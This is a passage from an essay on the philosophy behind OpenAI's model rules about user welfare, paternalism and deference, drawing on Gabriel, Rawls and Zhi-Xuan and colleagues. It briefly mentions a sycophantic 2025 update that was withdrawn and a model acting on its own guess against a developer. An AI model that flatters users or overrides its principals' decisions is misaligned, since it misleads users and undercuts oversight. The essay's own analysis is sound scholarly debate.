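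The text of October 2026 supports this third possibility in two places. The passage on paternalism, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A society's power to govern itself is hard to count as part of any one person's welfare. OpenAI then extends the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself, including those in the Spec. If a developer's instruction seems to overlook something, the model may say so but should not act on its own guess about what the developer would decide on reflection. A software company has no well-being to protect, and the model isn't supposed to defer to it for the sake of its employees' happiness. The worry seems to be about who makes the decision, whether it belongs to a lonely user or a corporation.

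### Explanations that need no theory

OpenAI could have arrived at most of the table without any view about the good life.

Users disagree about values, as OpenAI stresses in its March 2026 essay. A company that serves people with incompatible ideas of a good life has reason to set defaults and let each user change them. This explains the guidelines and the user-level rules but not the attachment rule, since people disagree about companion chatbots as much as about anything in the table.

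OpenAI's staff have the same disagreement, but the company writes that they can often reach real consensus, especially once they have to write down a trade-off precisely. Cass Sunstein called such results "incompletely theorized agreements" in 1995, when he described how judges agree on an outcome without sharing a theory. One employee may favor the fentanyl rule because lectures drive people away from help, and another because adults have a right to honest information. If the rules came about this way, there may be no single theory behind them.

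Another possible explanation is the model's ignorance, though this can justify deference and caution equally well. OpenAI says that a model can rely only on what it sees in the conversation, and rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The employee knows whether she has another job lined up, so the model should leave the decision to her. The model gives the woman in Oregon the same answer as someone in crisis because it can't tell them apart. Whether ignorance favors deference or caution depends on how bad a mistake would be, and judging that requires some idea of what is bad for people. A minimal idea is enough, since hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists all agree that it is terrible for a young man with a treatable depression to die.

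Competition also favors deference in many cases. OpenAI expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose customers, and the same must be true of OpenAI. Constantin notes that Microsoft, a rival, published its own rulebook for AI in September 2026, so customers can now compare the two. Tobacco executives would leave a chatbot that lectured them for another one. But flattery and companionship also attract users, and OpenAI's rules on these go against its commercial incentives. Competition explains the April 2025 update better than it explains the decision to withdraw it.

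The last explanation is that OpenAI wanted to limit its legal risk, which the 2025 text lists among its aims. The ban on erotica fits this explanation, and so does the timing of the strictest rules, because the section on real-world ties and the language on delusions and mania appeared two months after the Raine family sued. But a company governed by fear of lawsuits would probably refuse to discuss fentanyl at all. It would also have had no reason to tell its models that merely referring a user to a hotline is a violation, since that is about the safest response legally.

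Even together, these explanations are incomplete. OpenAI promises to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue, which requires some view of what benefits people. OpenAI needs such a view even though disagreement among users makes it harder to choose one.

### Gabriel on fair principles

In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguished six things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. The seven cases involve all of them. For example, the employee's request is an instruction, a thumbs-up for false praise is a revealed preference, and the rule on suicide protects an interest. Gabriel thought each had faults as the sole target and that a set of principles could combine them.

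He then argued that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair, not to discover the true moral theory. People will continue to disagree about morality, and an AI built on one group's beliefs would impose them on everyone else, even if those beliefs were correct. One method he considered was John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be.

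Someone behind the veil might be the manic user, the person who only wants rope to tie down a mattress, or the woman in Oregon. She would probably accept a strict rule for emergencies, because it would waste only a minute of the mattress owner's time and might protect the manic user's savings. She would want to be able to waive the warnings about drugs and house deposits. Her choice about the attachment rule is less certain. She would want a waiver if she thought she might be the housebound woman of 78, but might prefer not to have one if she thought she might be the man with the empty evenings.

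Critics can object that she needs some view of what makes a life go badly before she can choose. Rawls anticipated this and gave people behind the veil only a short list of things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Using only that list, she could agree to protect people's capacity for friendship but would have no reason to protect their desire for it.

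Another objection is that fairness is a moral idea, and some people reject the version of it that treats all ways of life alike. A devout user may think it wrong for a model to help a tobacco founder without comment. Gabriel can answer that this user still has a reason to accept fair terms, since a model that enforced moral views might enforce someone else's. This answer is persuasive as long as no single group expects to control the model, but it is weaker for the company that does control it.

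### Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on roles

In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticized the common assumption that human values can be reduced to preferences, which an AI should learn and satisfy. They argued that preferences leave out much of what people value. Two employees may both prefer to resign, one out of self-respect and the other out of spite, and a record of their preferences would not show the difference. People also have values they cannot put on one scale. There may be no fact about how many months' delay in buying a house would be as bad as another year of being passed over.

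"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role, rather than with preferences. Everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. On this view, a general-purpose assistant should follow them rather than do whatever the user prefers or promote the user's good as such.

The proposal fits the table surprisingly well. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must follow a client's decisions about the goals of a case. The lawyer should give candid advice, which may cover moral and economic considerations as well as the law. If a client's capacity to decide is diminished and the client is at risk of substantial harm, the lawyer may take protective action. These rules are close to how OpenAI treats the founder, the employee and the Iceland user. Psychologists may not have a sexual relationship with a current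 client, and the client can't waive the rule. The profession doesn't need to show that the relationship would be bad for the particular client, because therapists have a great deal of influence over what clients come to want. A chatbot may have similar influence after a year of nightly conversations.

OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026, when it put professional norms under care and added a default on following social norms.

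A preference theorist can argue that a role's norms are good, and worth following, when they tend to get people what they want. Some test from outside the role does seem necessary, because professions can be wrong. When Donald Oken surveyed American doctors in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979, a similar survey by Dennis Novack and colleagues found that 97 percent preferred to tell them. A model trained on the professional norms of 1961 would have lied to cancer patients for their own good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that patients had no part in negotiating that norm, and that it changed once they did.

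Much of the reply depends on who negotiates. At present OpenAI has the final say. According to Constantin, the company is asking members of the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version. They can comment but have no vote.

It is also unclear which role the standards would be for. A lawyer's client knows she is talking to a lawyer, but a novelist may use ChatGPT as a ghostwriter, as a tutor for her son and for company when she can't sleep. Each of these roles has different rules about when to give people what they ask for.
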